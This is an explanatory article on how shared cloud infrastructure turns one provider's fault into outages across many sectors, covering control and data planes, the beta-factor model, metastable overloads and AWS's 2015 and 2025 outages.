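# Cloud concentration and shared outages: how one provider's failure reaches many sectors, and what that implies for containing an AI problem

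## How cloud services are built and what a common-mode failure is

Cloud computing means renting computers, storage and ready-made software over the internet. Three American companies sell most of it: Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. The industry calls them hyperscale providers because they run very large data centres around the world. Banks, hospitals, courts, airlines and AI companies rent from them, and share buildings, networks and management software with many unrelated customers.

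Sharing a cloud provider is usually cheaper and more reliable than running a machine room in the basement. But it also means that organisations with no other connection can stop working within the same few minutes. This happened in October 2025, when a fault at AWS got past even careful designs because, as the analyst firm theCUBE Research understood it, those designs still relied on one set of management and name-lookup systems. Which parts customers share determines when one fault becomes an outage across many sectors. It also determines whether a problem that began inside AI infrastructure, much of which runs on the same providers' machines, would spread in the same way. Customers rarely see most of these shared parts.

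### What a bank rents

Suppose a bank runs a payment app in the cloud. It rents virtual servers, each of which uses part of a physical machine but behaves like a whole computer. This is called infrastructure as a service (IaaS). The bank also rents a database that the provider's staff keep running, which is a form of platform as a service (PaaS).

A customer opens her bank's app to pay for lunch. Her phone uses the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory, to turn the app's name into a numeric address. The request then crosses the cloud provider's network to a load balancer, which passes it to one of the bank's servers with spare capacity. That server requests her balance from the database, and the provider's identity system checks that the server has permission to read it. The servers and network equipment sit in buildings that need electricity and cooling.

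The bank wrote the app and owns the data, but it shares nearly everything else in that chain with other customers. It also shares two layers that the payment doesn't visibly use. One is the software that creates and changes rented resources. The other is global configuration, meaning settings such as usage limits and access rules that the provider copies to all its sites. The number of customers sharing a layer varies widely. A generator serves the tenants of one building, while one table of settings can affect customers on every continent. Engineers use the term blast radius for the set of customers, services or regions that a single fault can affect.

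### Zones and regions

Cloud providers work hard to limit the damage from physical accidents. A 2022 AWS whitepaper on fault isolation boundaries defines an availability zone as one or more data centres with their own power, networking and connectivity. Zones in the same area share no generators or cooling equipment, and they stand up to about 100 kilometres apart, so a flood or a failed substation should reach only one of them. They are still close enough for a database to keep matching copies in two zones with a delay of a few milliseconds. AWS also staggers its software updates so that a bad one should not reach every zone at once.

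A region is a group of at least three such zones in one geographic area. AWS keeps its regions separate, with some important exceptions. *Looking back at 10 years of compartmentalization at AWS* (2018), a post on All Things Distributed, the blog of Amazon's chief technology officer, recounts that when AWS opened its second region, in Ireland, its designers considered one seamless worldwide network, with a single file store that customers could reach and change from either place. They chose separate regions because errors in a single network could spread between regions and cause very large interruptions.

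Zones help only customers who use them properly. Say the payment app needs six servers to carry its normal traffic. With two in each of three zones, losing a zone leaves four servers to handle the work of six, and they may fail under the load. AWS recommends three per zone, nine in all, so that six remain if a zone is lost. AWS calls this static stability, meaning that the system keeps working without any changes when something it depends on is missing. It requires the bank to run 50% more servers than it needs on a normal day. Many customers would rather save the money and order replacements when a zone fails, which is reasonable as long as the ordering system still works.

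### Control plane and data plane

That ordering system is part of the control plane, the systems that create, change, authorise and route cloud resources. The data plane does the work of the running service, such as serving a payment request or reading a stored balance. Both terms come from network routers, where the control plane writes and distributes the rules that the data plane follows to move packets.

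To start a virtual server, the control plane has to find a physical machine with room, attach a network connection and a disk, issue credentials and apply the firewall rules. Data planes are simpler, and AWS reports that they fail less often as a result. A server that is already running doesn't need the control plane, even to restart. The American bank Capital One gives an example in *Advice for building resilient systems in AWS*. If the screen for reconfiguring a load balancer breaks, the load balancer should keep passing requests under its current settings.

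If the payment app loses its control plane, customers can keep making purchases, but the bank can't add servers for the evening rush or replace one that fails. It may also be unable to move the app to another region if the move requires creating anything new.

AWS runs a small set of global services that are exceptions to regional separation. For most of them, a single region holds the control plane while copies of the data plane run everywhere. The identity service for all of AWS's commercial regions has its control plane in us-east-1, the Northern Virginia region, as does Route 53, AWS's DNS service. If the bank runs its app in Frankfurt, its existing permissions and addresses keep working when Virginia has problems, because the data planes are local or widely distributed, but a new permission or a changed address has to go through Virginia. Creating a storage container in any commercial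 region also depends on us-east-1, because AWS checks there that nobody else has taken the name. AWS re:Post's *Reducing control plane dependencies in us-east-1*, a customer guide on AWS's advice site, lists the same dependencies.

The tool that AWS sells for moving an application out of a failing region has the same split. According to AWS's *Data and control planes for Region switch*, the functions for writing and editing an evacuation plan run in us-east-1, in Virginia, while the functions for carrying it out run in every region. During a us-east-1 outage, a bank can therefore use a plan it has already written but may be unable to write a new one.

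This arrangement is a design choice. AWS puts its China regions and its US government regions in separate partitions, each with its own identity system, so a failure of the identity service in one partition does not reach the others. Within the commercial partition, AWS chose a single point of administration, presumably because customers want one account and one set of permissions wherever they operate.

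### Common-mode, cascade and contagion

Reliability engineers worried about shared causes long before the cloud, mostly in nuclear plants and on oil rigs. Electropedia's *common cause failures* (2015), an entry in the online dictionary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, defines them as failures of multiple items, "which would otherwise be considered independent", from a single cause. The quoted words exclude two servers on one power strip, which nobody would call independent, but include two banks in different cities that look independent until one setting stops both.

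A common-mode failure, in the broad sense that is useful for clouds, happens when several supposedly separate systems fail together because they share a cause or a component. The systems can fail in different ways, as when a bank's app freezes and a hospital's booking page shows an error. Formal definitions differ. In the international standard that IADC Lexicon's *Common Mode Failures* reproduces, common-mode failures occur in the same way, possibly from different causes, and common-cause failure is a separate term. Electropedia's *common mode failure* (2014), which takes its wording from the International Atomic Energy Agency, requires both the same manner and a single cause. The technical note *On the definition of common-cause failures*, in the journal *Nuclear Safety*, criticized the phrase "common-cause failure" for meaning different things to different people.

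Such failures matter because they defeat redundancy. Nine servers in three zones protect the bank against the loss of a zone, but not against a bad access rule that applies to all nine.

A cascading failure, by contrast, spreads step by step, with each failed part overloading or disabling the next. Ian Dobson, who studies blackouts, describes in *Analysis of Cascading Infrastructure Failures* how each failure in a series weakens the system and makes further failures more likely. The standard quoted in IADC Lexicon's *Common Cause Failure* specifies that common-cause failures "are not consequences of each other". The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Item C-13* similarly lists domino sequences separately from simultaneous failures due to a single fault.

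A third mechanism is contagion between customers who trade with each other. If a bank's app is down, a café can't take payments, so it can't pay its baker. The baker's own computers are fine, but he is missing the money he is owed. *Controlling Cascading Failure*, a study of linked infrastructures such as power and water, describes services that fall short "through no malfunction of their own", a phrase that also fits the baker.

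A different component, one without the fault, would have protected the later victim of a common-mode failure. In a cascade, the victim needed a break in the chain, such as a fallback or a limit on how often a failed request repeats. Cash in reserve would have protected the baker. A remedy for one kind of failure can be useless against another, and real outages mix them, so the awkward cases are worth working through.

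When one data centre loses power, every tenant with nothing outside the building loses service at once, perhaps including a hospital and a bank that never thought of themselves as linked. This is a common-mode failure among those tenants but a single failure among zones, which are designed to absorb it. The bank with nine servers is barely affected. However, tenants without spare capacity all ask the control plane for new servers in the surviving zones, and meanwhile their remaining servers take the full load. AWS warns that this load can overwhelm those servers. If they go down, the power cut has started a cascade, and the customers who lose service in it may have had nothing in the building that lost power.

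**One faulty setting reaches every region.** On 12 June 2025 Google Cloud's staff put out a usage-limit policy that contained blank fields by mistake. BTW Media, a trade outlet working from Google's incident report, describes how the policy reached the databases of every region within seconds and crashed the software that read it in each one. Google had released that software region by region two weeks earlier without trouble, because no policy had yet triggered the faulty part. This was a common-mode failure with a worldwide blast radius, not a cascade, because each region crashed on the same policy and would have done so even if all the others had stayed healthy. Spreading work over several Google regions did not by itself protect customers. Many services that were already running kept running, as the split between planes would predict.

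**A customer can fail because its supplier's supplier failed.** Suppose the bank now has its own data centre and no cloud account. It buys fraud checks from a vendor, which uses an identity-verification company whose systems all run in one cloud region. If that region fails, verification stops, so the fraud checks stop and the bank declines every payment. Between the vendor and the bank this is a cascade, because one failure caused the other. If a hotel chain and a court use the same verification company, they fail too. None of the three caused the others' failures, so between them it is a common-mode failure. Both terms can apply to one outage because each describes a relation between two failures, and an outage contains many such pairs. The bank could not have found the shared component from its own contracts.

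### What market share measures

Market share is the usual shorthand for cloud concentration. In the third quarter of 2026, AWS had 26% of the market, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%, or 61% together, according to figures from the market analyst Synergy Research Group reported in Haranas's *Cloud Market Share Q3* (2026). A year earlier the shares were 29%, 20% and 13%. These are shares of worldwide spending on IaaS, PaaS and hosted private cloud (machines that a provider runs for a single customer). TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026) puts that spending at $167.7 billion for the quarter.

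Estimates of cloud market share depend on who defines the market. For the last quarter of 2025, the research firm Omdia gave AWS 32%, Microsoft 22% and Google 12%, according to TechRadar's *Cloud spending soars as hyperscalers up AI investment* (2026). Synergy Research Group's shares for the same quarter were 28%, 21% and 14%, according to TechInsights' *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion*. ITPro's *Cloud infrastructure spending just hit an eight-year high* (2026) cites an August 2025 figure from Gartner, another research firm, that put AWS at about 37%. Counting only public cloud, which excludes hosted private cloud, raises the top three's combined share to 67%, according to Synergy's *Q2 Cloud Market Passes $143 Billion; Highest Growth Rate in Eight Years* (2026).

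These figures all measure money, which is a poor proxy for dependence. They don't show, for example, where the work runs. AWS says that most of its customers can meet their reliability goals in a single region, and it warns that running in two requires careful separation, regular rehearsal and some tolerance for lost data. A provider with a 26% share poses a different risk if its customers cluster in one region than if they are spread out. In AWS's list of major post-event summaries, as of July 2026, 11 of the 18 titles include Northern Virginia or US East, including every one since 2022. This shows where the company's most disruptive events have tended to happen, but it is not a failure rate, because the Northern Virginia region (us-east-1) is also AWS's oldest and a very large one.

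Market shares also don't show how much customers depend on global services. A German bank's spending in Frankfurt counts toward AWS's total like any other spending, but the total doesn't show that the bank can change its permissions and addresses only through Virginia. BTW Media's *The region customers can leave but not always escape* describes a simpler problem, in which a healthy copy in another region sits idle because the application still sends every request to the failed one. The figures also leave out the bank that lost its fraud checks despite having no cloud account.

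A falling market share can also mislead. AWS's share fell three points in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while its quarterly sales rose from $33 billion to $46 billion. Other sellers grew faster, many of them on AI, and Synergy now attributes about a third of the market to AI-specific services. Synergy's ranking includes Anthropic at 2% and SpaceX, which has absorbed the AI company xAI, at 3%. An AI company can be listed as a separate provider while it rents machines from a larger one on the same list. The market then looks less concentrated, even though a fault at the larger provider would still stop both.

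## What theory and tests say about shared failures

Whether an outage stays small depends on how often supposedly separate copies of a service fail at the same time, which market share doesn't show. Reliability engineers have quantified this since the 1970s, and the basic arithmetic can be done by hand.

### The beta-factor model

Suppose the bank runs its payment app in two zones, and each zone is down 0.1% of the time, or nearly nine hours a year. If the zones failed independently, both would be down at once 0.001 × 0.001 of the time, which is one part in a million, or about half a minute a year.

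The weak point is the word "independently". Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, date the first guideline on modelling shared causes to a 1975 safety study of American nuclear reactors. According to *A Proposal for Enhancing IEC 61508 Methodology* (2024), the method that engineers now use most widely is the beta-factor model. It splits the failures of each copy into two groups. A fraction β (beta) comes from causes that stop every copy at once, and the rest comes from causes that stop only one. If q is the share of time that one copy is down, then for two copies:

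share of time both are down = βq + ((1 − β)q)²

Here βq is the contribution from shared failures, and the squared term is the contribution from separate failures that overlap. With q = 0.001 and β = 0.05, shared failures contribute 50 in a million and overlapping separate failures add about 0.9 in a million. Both zones are therefore down about 0.0051% of the time, or roughly 27 minutes a year, which is about 51 times as long as if they failed independently. The 5% of each zone's failures that have a shared cause account for 98% of the time when both zones are down.

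Adding a third zone cuts the total by less than 2%, because it nearly eliminates the overlap of independent failures but leaves the 50-in-a-million chance of a shared failure unchanged. Halving β, the fraction of failures that are shared, nearly halves the total. ReliaSoft's *The Beta Factor Method* has a similar result for a pair of redundant disks with 8% of failures shared. The chance of losing both within a year is 0.0016, compared with 0.0003 if shared causes are ignored.

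The 5% is only an assumption, and the answer depends almost entirely on it. Google's availability goals allow a rough check. *Cloud outsourcing and financial stability risks* (Asensio, Bouveret and Harris, 2021) reports that Google Cloud aimed for each zone to be available 99.9% of the time and each region 99.99%. Two independent zones at 99.9% would give 99.9999%. The formula gives 99.99% only if β is about 10%. These are goals, not measurements, and a provider may promise less than it expects to deliver. Still, Google was not planning for zones to fail anywhere near independently.

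The beta-factor model is crude because it assumes that a common cause stops every component in the group, as PTC's *Beta Factor Model* explains. It can't represent a fault that stops two regions out of thirty. The alpha-factor model, a variant, gives a separate fraction to each possible number of failed copies, but someone has to estimate all those fractions from very few events. Software poses a different problem because identical copies contain identical bugs. In *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method*, Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2022) adapted the model to the software in digital control systems. They looked for both a shared cause and a coupling mechanism, meaning whatever connects the copies to that cause. In the cloud, the system that copies global settings to every region is a coupling mechanism.

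### Average risk and joint risk

If ten firms run their own machine rooms and each is down for 10 hours a year, together they lose 100 firm-hours a year. If they all move to one shared cloud that is down for 2 hours a year, the loss falls to 20 firm-hours, so each firm is right to move.

But on the shared cloud, all ten firms are down together for 2 hours a year. With separate machine rooms and unrelated faults, two or more are down at the same time for about half an hour a year, and three or more for about six seconds. Whether the shared cloud is worse depends on how the harm grows with the number of firms down. A customer whose bank's app fails can pay with another bank's card, but if ten banks fail at once, that card probably fails too. In this example, the shared cloud does more harm overall if an hour with all ten firms down is more than fifty times as bad as an hour with one down. That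 ratio is probably near ten for ten bakeries' websites, but it could be far above fifty for the banks that handle most of a country's payments.

The providers' case rests on the fall from 100 to 20, and even their critics accept much of it. VoxEU's *Systemic consequences of outsourcing to the cloud*, a column by the economists Danielsson and Macrae, describes in-house computing at banks as expensive, inefficient and relatively insecure. Asensio and colleagues cite a study by Aldasoro and others which found that heavier dependence on cloud services went with lower costs from cyber incidents. But that study measured dependence by country and its data included only small losses, so it can't settle what happens in a large outage. In 2019 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, saw no immediate threat to financial stability from banks' use of the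 cloud (*Third-party dependencies in cloud services*).

Danielsson and Macrae object that the cloud "lowers volatility and fattens the tails", making small failures rarer and the largest ones more damaging. Banks that run their own systems choose different designs, so a fault in one design doesn't affect the others, which they compare to herd immunity. Banks that outsource also lose the staff who could improvise in a crisis. When the provider fails, all its customers want help at once, and banks may have to wait behind defence and government. They think a financial crisis would usually require a coincidence, such as a long outage during a panic like that of autumn 2008, rather than an outage alone.

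The herd-immunity argument seems right in direction but is easy to overstate, because firms with separate machine rooms often buy the same software. In May 2017 the WannaCry malware exploited one flaw in Windows and reached about 200,000 devices in more than a hundred countries, including many in the UK's health service. It did not need a shared cloud provider to spread. *On market concentration and cybersecurity risk* (Geer, Jardine and Leverett, 2020) uses WannaCry as an example of software monoculture, the dependence of many organisations on one product. Its example of a shared service is Dyn, which answered DNS queries for other firms. A 2016 attack on Dyn disrupted 69 internet companies, including Netflix, Spotify and Airbnb. If each company had run its own DNS, an attack on one would not have affected the others, although each would have been easier to take offline.

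Geer and colleagues also work out when a small firm should hand its security to a large one. Suppose the small firm repels 75% of attacks and the large one 99.9%. If each faces one attack, the small firm is much safer moving. But a large provider attracts more attacks, and its chance of repelling all of them falls to about 75% after 287. Beyond that point, a small firm that would have faced only one attack on its own is less safe with the provider. The calculation assumes that attacks succeed or fail independently and that one successful attack on the provider reaches every customer. Neither is quite true, because a filter that stops one phishing email usually stops its copies, and a breach of one system rarely opens all the others. The calculation is therefore better evidence that the benefit has a limit than of where that limit is.

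Splitting the market among more providers could weaken security. Brolley, Cimon and Riordan (2020) modelled financial infrastructure companies that compete while facing a cyber-attacker. Competition lowered both fees and spending on security, so competing providers could be more vulnerable than a single platform.

Asensio and colleagues, writing for the EU's securities regulator, tried to estimate the risk of firms failing together. Their model has twenty clearing members, the banks and brokers through which others settle trades at a clearing house. Each hour, a working firm has a fixed chance of going down, and a firm that is down has a fixed chance of recovering. The researchers estimated these chances from Google Cloud's outage records and, as a proxy for in-house systems, those of ten clearing houses. In-house outages began in 0.18% of hours and had a 78% chance of ending each hour. Cloud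 outages began in 0.056% of hours and had a 24% chance of ending each hour. The cloud failed about a third as often but took more than three times as long to recover. On these rounded figures, average downtime is almost the same for both, at about 20 hours a year. The researchers assume that the cloud is better on average, which their data barely support.

They counted an event as systemic when at least three firms were down together for two hours. Cloud outsourcing made such events about a thousand times as likely. This figure is an order-of-magnitude estimate at best, because the article's text and parameter list differ on the number of providers (four or five) and the number of firms that make an event systemic (three or four). They also assume that in-house outages are independent and that a cloud outage stops every customer of that provider, and both assumptions raise the ratio.

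The model's result about repair is more robust. If only outages of eight hours or more do systemic harm, doubling the cloud's repair rate met the paper's target, but halving the number of outages didn't. Raising the hourly chance of recovery from 24% to 48% cuts the share of outages that last eight hours or more from about 15% to about 1%.

### When an overload outlives its trigger

Repair takes longest when an overload sustains itself after its trigger is gone, usually through retries or restarts. Bronson and colleagues called this a metastable failure in *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (2021), drawing on incidents at Facebook.

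Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022) studied such failures at other companies in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, and their slides include an example. A server can handle 1,000 requests a second and receives 700. A background job on the same machine then cuts its capacity to 600. Requests pile up, and clients that have waited too long resend theirs. If each client resends once, the server receives 1,400 requests a second. When the background job ends, capacity returns to 1,000, but requests keep timing out and clients keep resending them. The server could handle the original 700 if the resending stopped.

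Whether this can happen depends on how busy the server was beforehand. Huang and colleagues derive a safe load, below which a system always recovers once the trigger has gone:

safe load = normal capacity ÷ (w_L × w_C)

Here w_L is the largest factor by which the feedback can multiply the work, and w_C is the largest factor by which it can divide the capacity. In the example w_L is 2 and w_C is 1, so the safe load is 500 requests a second, and a server handling 700 is vulnerable. The safe load drops to about 333 if clients may retry twice, and no load is safe if they may retry forever.

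Operators deliberately run systems above the safe load because idle machines cost money. A database that can answer 300 requests a second can support 3,000 if a cache, a store of recent answers, handles 90% of them. If the cache is wiped, all 3,000 reach the database. The database slows down, and the application times out before it can refill the cache, so the cache stays empty. This loop keeps capacity low even without retries. Restarts can also add to an overload, as in the restart loop at Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service in September 2026.

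Huang and colleagues went through hundreds of public incident reports and found 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations. They attribute at least four of AWS's 15 major outages in the preceding decade to this mechanism. Retries sustained more than half of the failures, and engineers ended more than half by cutting the load. Of the outages with a stated length, 35% lasted four to ten hours. Huang and colleagues had to use their own judgement where reports were vague, and companies publish reports mainly on severe incidents, so the count is weak evidence of how common the failures are. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) describes them as rare overall but surprisingly common among widely reported cloud outages, which fits these findings.

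Brooker (2021), an engineer who writes about large computer systems, welcomed the Bronson paper but thought it overstated its novelty, since people in control engineering, health care and operations research already knew of such problems. This earlier knowledge is a reason to take the mechanism more seriously.

### The DynamoDB event of September 2015

DynamoDB is a database service that AWS rents to customers and uses inside many of its own products. It spreads each table over many storage servers. A separate metadata service keeps the list of which server holds which pieces of each table, and each storage server regularly fetches its own part of that list. If that part doesn't arrive within a time limit, the server stops accepting customers' requests and tries to fetch it again. This rule is sensible because a server with an out-of-date list could return wrong data.

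According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, the margin disappeared after customers began using a new feature that let them add extra indexes to their tables. Each index added entries to the lists. For some large tables the lists doubled or tripled within months, and fetching them began to take nearly as long as the time limit allowed. AWS was not monitoring the size of the lists closely enough to notice.

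At 2:19 a.m. Pacific time on 20 September 2015, a brief network fault in the US-East region cut off some of DynamoDB's storage servers. They would normally have fetched their lists from the metadata service and carried on, but many requested them at once. The lists were already slow to produce, and the service missed the time limit. The servers took themselves out of use and retried, which slowed the metadata service further, so healthy servers making routine checks also missed the limit and dropped out. Some servers fetched their lists successfully and then failed the next check. By 2:37 a.m. about 55% of customers' requests to DynamoDB were failing, although the network had recovered.

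AWS's engineers tried to add capacity to the metadata service, but it was too overloaded to process the administrative commands. At 5:06 a.m. they paused requests to the service, which reduced the load enough for them to add capacity and let the storage servers back in. Most customers could work normally again at 7:10 a.m. The outage lasted nearly five hours, although the network fault was brief.

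In terms of the safe-load formula, the growing lists had increased the work each request required until the service was vulnerable, and the network fault was only the trigger. A bigger fault months earlier might have caused no outage. Copies of the metadata service ran in several data centres, but they didn't help because an overload isn't confined to one site. The event was a common-mode failure for other AWS products that relied on DynamoDB. The queueing service, the monitoring service and the system that adds and removes virtual servers all had errors that morning.

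### Static stability and cells

Virtual servers that were already running kept working throughout the event. AWS could not reliably add new ones or remove broken ones until well after 7:10, and it took until 10:52 a.m. to clear the backlog of requested changes. Customers who had planned to add servers for the morning had to wait, but those who already had enough running were not affected by the delay.

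This is static stability, and the queueing service shows that a system can lack it without anyone noticing. The service kept a local copy of the information about each queue, so it didn't have to look it up in DynamoDB every time it sent or received a message. But it refreshed that copy often, and when AWS shut off DynamoDB traffic to let the database recover, the refreshes failed, and so did many messages. A statically stable version would have kept using the old copy. AWS promised to change the service so that sending and receiving would survive a long loss of access to the table. The drawback is that an old copy can be wrong. It might still list a deleted queue, or an identity system relying on one might accept a revoked password.

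Another way to limit shared failures is to divide a service into self-contained parts, which engineers call cells. AWS said it would divide DynamoDB into many metadata services, each handling only some of the storage servers. If a service has twenty equal cells and each customer belongs to one, an overload in one cell reaches about 5% of customers. Cells divide the load or data, whereas replicated copies all carry the same load or the same data.

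Cells are the providers' best answer to the ten-firm problem. If the ten firms are in ten cells, each down for 2 hours a year from unrelated causes, the loss is still 20 firm-hours, but the firms are almost never down together. Both the average downtime and the risk of joint failure are then lower than in the machine rooms. In the beta-factor model, however, if 5% of each cell's downtime comes from faults that reach every cell, all ten firms are down together for about six minutes a year. A global setting, an identity system or the component that sends each request to its cell could cause such a fault. Google's faulty policy of June 2025 spread within seconds between regions, which are much more separate than cells. Six minutes is still far better than 2 hours, so dividing a service is worthwhile even when some faults reach every cell.

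### What the tests found

In a fault-injection test, engineers break something on purpose and watch what happens. Netflix popularized the practice with Chaos Monkey, a program that shuts down the company's servers at random. This tests the loss of one machine, which redundancy handles well.

Huang and colleagues tested the harder case by building small systems and pushing them into metastable failure. In one experiment, a database with three copies served about 6,200 requests a second, while clients waited up to three seconds for an answer and retried up to four times. The researchers then took processing power away from the main copy for a few seconds:

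| Processing power removed | Duration | Load | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78% | 10 seconds | normal | recovered |
| 80% | 10 seconds | normal | never recovered |
| 80% | 9 seconds | normal | recovered |
| 80% | 10 seconds | about 30% lower | recovered |

In the failed run, attempted requests tripled to about 20,000 a second and useful work fell by about 90%. The researchers watched for 500 seconds to rule out a late recovery. A difference of one second or two percentage points separated a brief slowdown from a lasting outage. A team that tested only the 78% case would have wrongly concluded that its database was safe.

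The researchers' second experiment used a web application with a cache in front of its database. At low traffic, the system recovered even when they wiped the whole cache. At higher traffic, losing part of the cache kept it down for the full hour they watched. Doubling the clients' time limit from one second to two made it harder to push the system into this failure, but slowed the detection of real faults.

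Huang and colleagues describe a peak-load test at Twitter, in which engineers push extra traffic at a service to see whether it copes. Such tests are common in the industry, and this one was on a mature core service that had been through regular stress tests for years. The load peaked after about 48 minutes, and the share of successful requests began to fall. Operators cut the load at about 83 minutes and again at 106, leaving it more than 20% below its level before the peak, but the success rate kept falling. It stopped falling only after they had cut enough load, and it stayed below the service's target until they restarted the service. Waiting requests had filled the memory, so the software spent its time clearing it, which left more requests waiting. The researchers reproduced this loop in a small program. According to the paper, similar incidents had happened many times at Twitter, and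 engineers had attributed them to slow back ends, badly configured memory or too few servers.

A failover drill goes further than a load test. Staff take a zone or region out of use and check whether the others can carry its traffic. Companies seldom publish how often they run these drills or what breaks, so there is much less public evidence about drills than about overloads.

Even a good drill doesn't reproduce all the conditions of a real outage. Staff usually choose the time, and the control plane is working, so they can stop if something goes wrong. In a real outage, other customers are trying to move at the same time and may take the spare capacity first. Real incidents can also have more than one trigger, as 45% of those that Huang and colleagues studied did. Drill results also go out of date. DynamoDB would probably have passed a network-fault drill in the spring of 2015, before the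 lists grew, and failed the same drill in September.

Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, consider it infeasible to find the weaknesses that lead to these failures by testing unless engineers first narrow the vast range of settings and behaviours. They propose using queueing models and simulations to decide which conditions to test on real systems. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (2026) models a retry storm as a loop in which congestion causes clients to retry and the retries sustain the congestion. That loop needs both the clients and the server, so testing either one alone would miss it.

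### Spreading work over regions and providers

To avoid depending on one region or one company, a bank can run its systems in two regions of the same provider or with two providers. Regulators can also encourage different banks to choose different providers, as Danielsson and Macrae suggest for banks that offer similar essential services.

The best estimate of how much a backup provider helps comes from a model, not measurement. When Asensio and colleagues gave every firm in the model a backup with another provider, the joint risk, which had risen a thousandfold, fell back to about the level of separate in-house systems, because two providers would have to fail at once. They say an independent copy run by the same provider would do as well, if it really were independent.

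That result depends on three assumptions, and each is doubtful. The first is that switching is instant and free of errors. Suppose a firm's provider is down for 2 hours a year and its backup is equally reliable. If their outages are unrelated and every switch works, the firm is down for less than two seconds a year. If one switch in ten fails, it is down for about 12 minutes. The reliability of the switch matters far more than that of the second provider, but the firm uses the switch only in emergencies.

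The model also treats the providers' outages as independent. Asensio and colleagues acknowledge that shared vulnerabilities would weaken the benefit, and they base the assumption partly on conversations with market participants, who expected providers to differ in their security. But two clouds can depend on the same DNS company or identity vendor, and both run the same bank's software. Engineer errors and latent bugs triggered about 45% of the failures in Huang and colleagues' study, and a bank can install the same faulty update on both clouds. Running different software on each cloud would avoid this, but the bank would have to write and maintain everything twice.

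The model also leaves out the effect on the provider that receives the work. If many customers leave a failed provider at once, their traffic could overload the new one, which probably runs above its safe load like everyone else. Failover within one provider can also spread a fault, as it did in Microsoft's outage of November 2026.

Running in a second region of the same provider is simpler than adding a second provider because the tools are the same. It protects against fires, floods and most regional faults, but not against failures in a shared control plane or a bad worldwide setting. A second provider protects against those too, but staff have to know both systems, copy data between companies and keep two sets of permissions consistent. Asensio and colleagues left these costs out of their model. For a shop that loses a few hours' sales a year, even a second region may cost more than the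 outages. A backup is easier to justify for a payment system, especially if only a few functions have to keep working and a simple version of them can run elsewhere.

Assigning different banks to different providers is cheaper, since each bank still runs only one system. With five of the ten firms on each of two clouds, one outage stops five firms instead of ten. This helps if the harm rises steeply between five and ten. In the clearing model it wouldn't be enough, because each provider serves about five of the twenty firms and stopping three can cause a systemic event.

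An individual bank has little reason to pay for the benefit its backup would bring to the wider system, because its own customers lose about as much whether it fails alone or alongside nine others. Asensio and colleagues find that firms may therefore choose not to buy a backup even when the system would be better off if they all did, and suggest that regulators may have to require one.

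## Configuration and control-plane faults in the providers' own reports

Between June and October 2025, Google, AWS and Microsoft each had an outage that reached customers in many industries, and each then published a post-incident report giving the timeline, the causes and the planned repairs. The initial cause in all three was a bad setting or address sent out by the software that distributes them, not a fire, a power cut or a broken cable. Spreading work over zones gave no protection, but spreading it over regions helped a good deal at AWS and much less at Google and Microsoft.

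### AWS, October 2025: an empty address record

Programs that use the DynamoDB database in Northern Virginia normally look up the same DNS name, which leads to a large fleet of load balancers. AWS keeps changing this fleet as it adds capacity or replaces broken machines, so it has hundreds of thousands of DNS records for the service and uses software to update them. According to AWS, this software has two parts. The DNS Planner writes a plan that lists the load balancers that should answer for each name and the share of traffic each should get. The DNS Enactor copies the plan into Route 53. AWS runs three Enactors in separate zones, and any of them can do the whole job.

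Before an Enactor starts on a plan, it checks once that the plan is newer than the last one applied. It then works through the names in turn and tries again if another Enactor is busy with the same one. This usually takes so little time that the check is still valid at the end. Late on 19 October 2025 it wasn't:

1. One Enactor ran unusually slowly and had to retry its update for several names. Meanwhile the Planner produced many newer plans.
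2. A second Enactor picked up one of the newer plans and quickly applied it to every name.
3. The second Enactor then began its routine clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied.
4. At about the same moment, the slow Enactor reached the main DynamoDB name and overwrote the new plan with its old one. Its check dated from before the second Enactor's update.
5. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now the live one, and with it every numeric address in the record.

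From 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, programs that looked up DynamoDB's name got no address to connect to. The deletion also left the records in a state that no Enactor could update, so staff had to repair them by hand.

Engineers call this a race condition, because the result depends on the timing of two processes. The three Enactors ran in separate zones but wrote to the same records, and this particular fault could not have happened with only one. Zones did not protect customers either, because AWS produces a single plan for the whole region, which makes capacity easier to manage.

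The outage mostly stayed within the Virginia region. Customers who kept copies of their tables in other regions could use those copies, although updates to and from Virginia lagged until 2:32 a.m. However, some customers could not sign in to AWS's management website, even for other regions. Until 1:20 a.m., customers of Redshift, AWS's data-analysis service, could not run queries anywhere in the world with one common type of login, because Redshift was looking up those users' groups in Virginia, which AWS calls a defect. A bank in Frankfurt could have missed this dependency even after reading AWS's list of global services carefully.

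AWS's engineers identified DNS as the source at 12:38 a.m. By 1:15 a temporary fix had restored some internal tools they needed for the rest of the repair, and by 2:25 they had restored all the DNS information. Customers reconnected over the next 15 minutes as their cached DNS records expired, less than three hours after the event began. But AWS puts the end of the event at 2:20 p.m., nearly twelve hours later.

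### Why the repair of the address was not the end

Virtual servers that were already running stayed healthy throughout. The trouble was in starting new ones, and it went through several queues.

The first queue concerned leases. A system called DropletWorkflow Manager manages the physical machines that run customers' virtual servers. It holds a lease on each machine, a time-limited record that it has to renew every few minutes with a check that uses DynamoDB. While DynamoDB was unreachable, the leases slowly expired. A machine without a lease can keep running its existing servers, but AWS won't place a new one on it. Customers who asked for new servers received an error about insufficient capacity, even though the machines were there.

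When DynamoDB came back at 2:25 a.m., the manager tried to renew leases across the whole region. There were so many that attempts timed out, and each timeout added another attempt to the queue. AWS calls this metastable failure congestive collapse. The engineers had no established procedure for it. After trying several remedies, they limited the incoming work at 4:14 a.m. and restarted some of the manager's machines, which emptied their queues. All the leases were back at 5:28 a.m.

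New servers now started, but many couldn't reach anything. A second system, Network Manager, sends each new server the settings it needs to connect to other servers, and it had hours of delayed changes to process. By 6:21 a.m. it was falling behind, and its delays didn't return to normal until 10:36.

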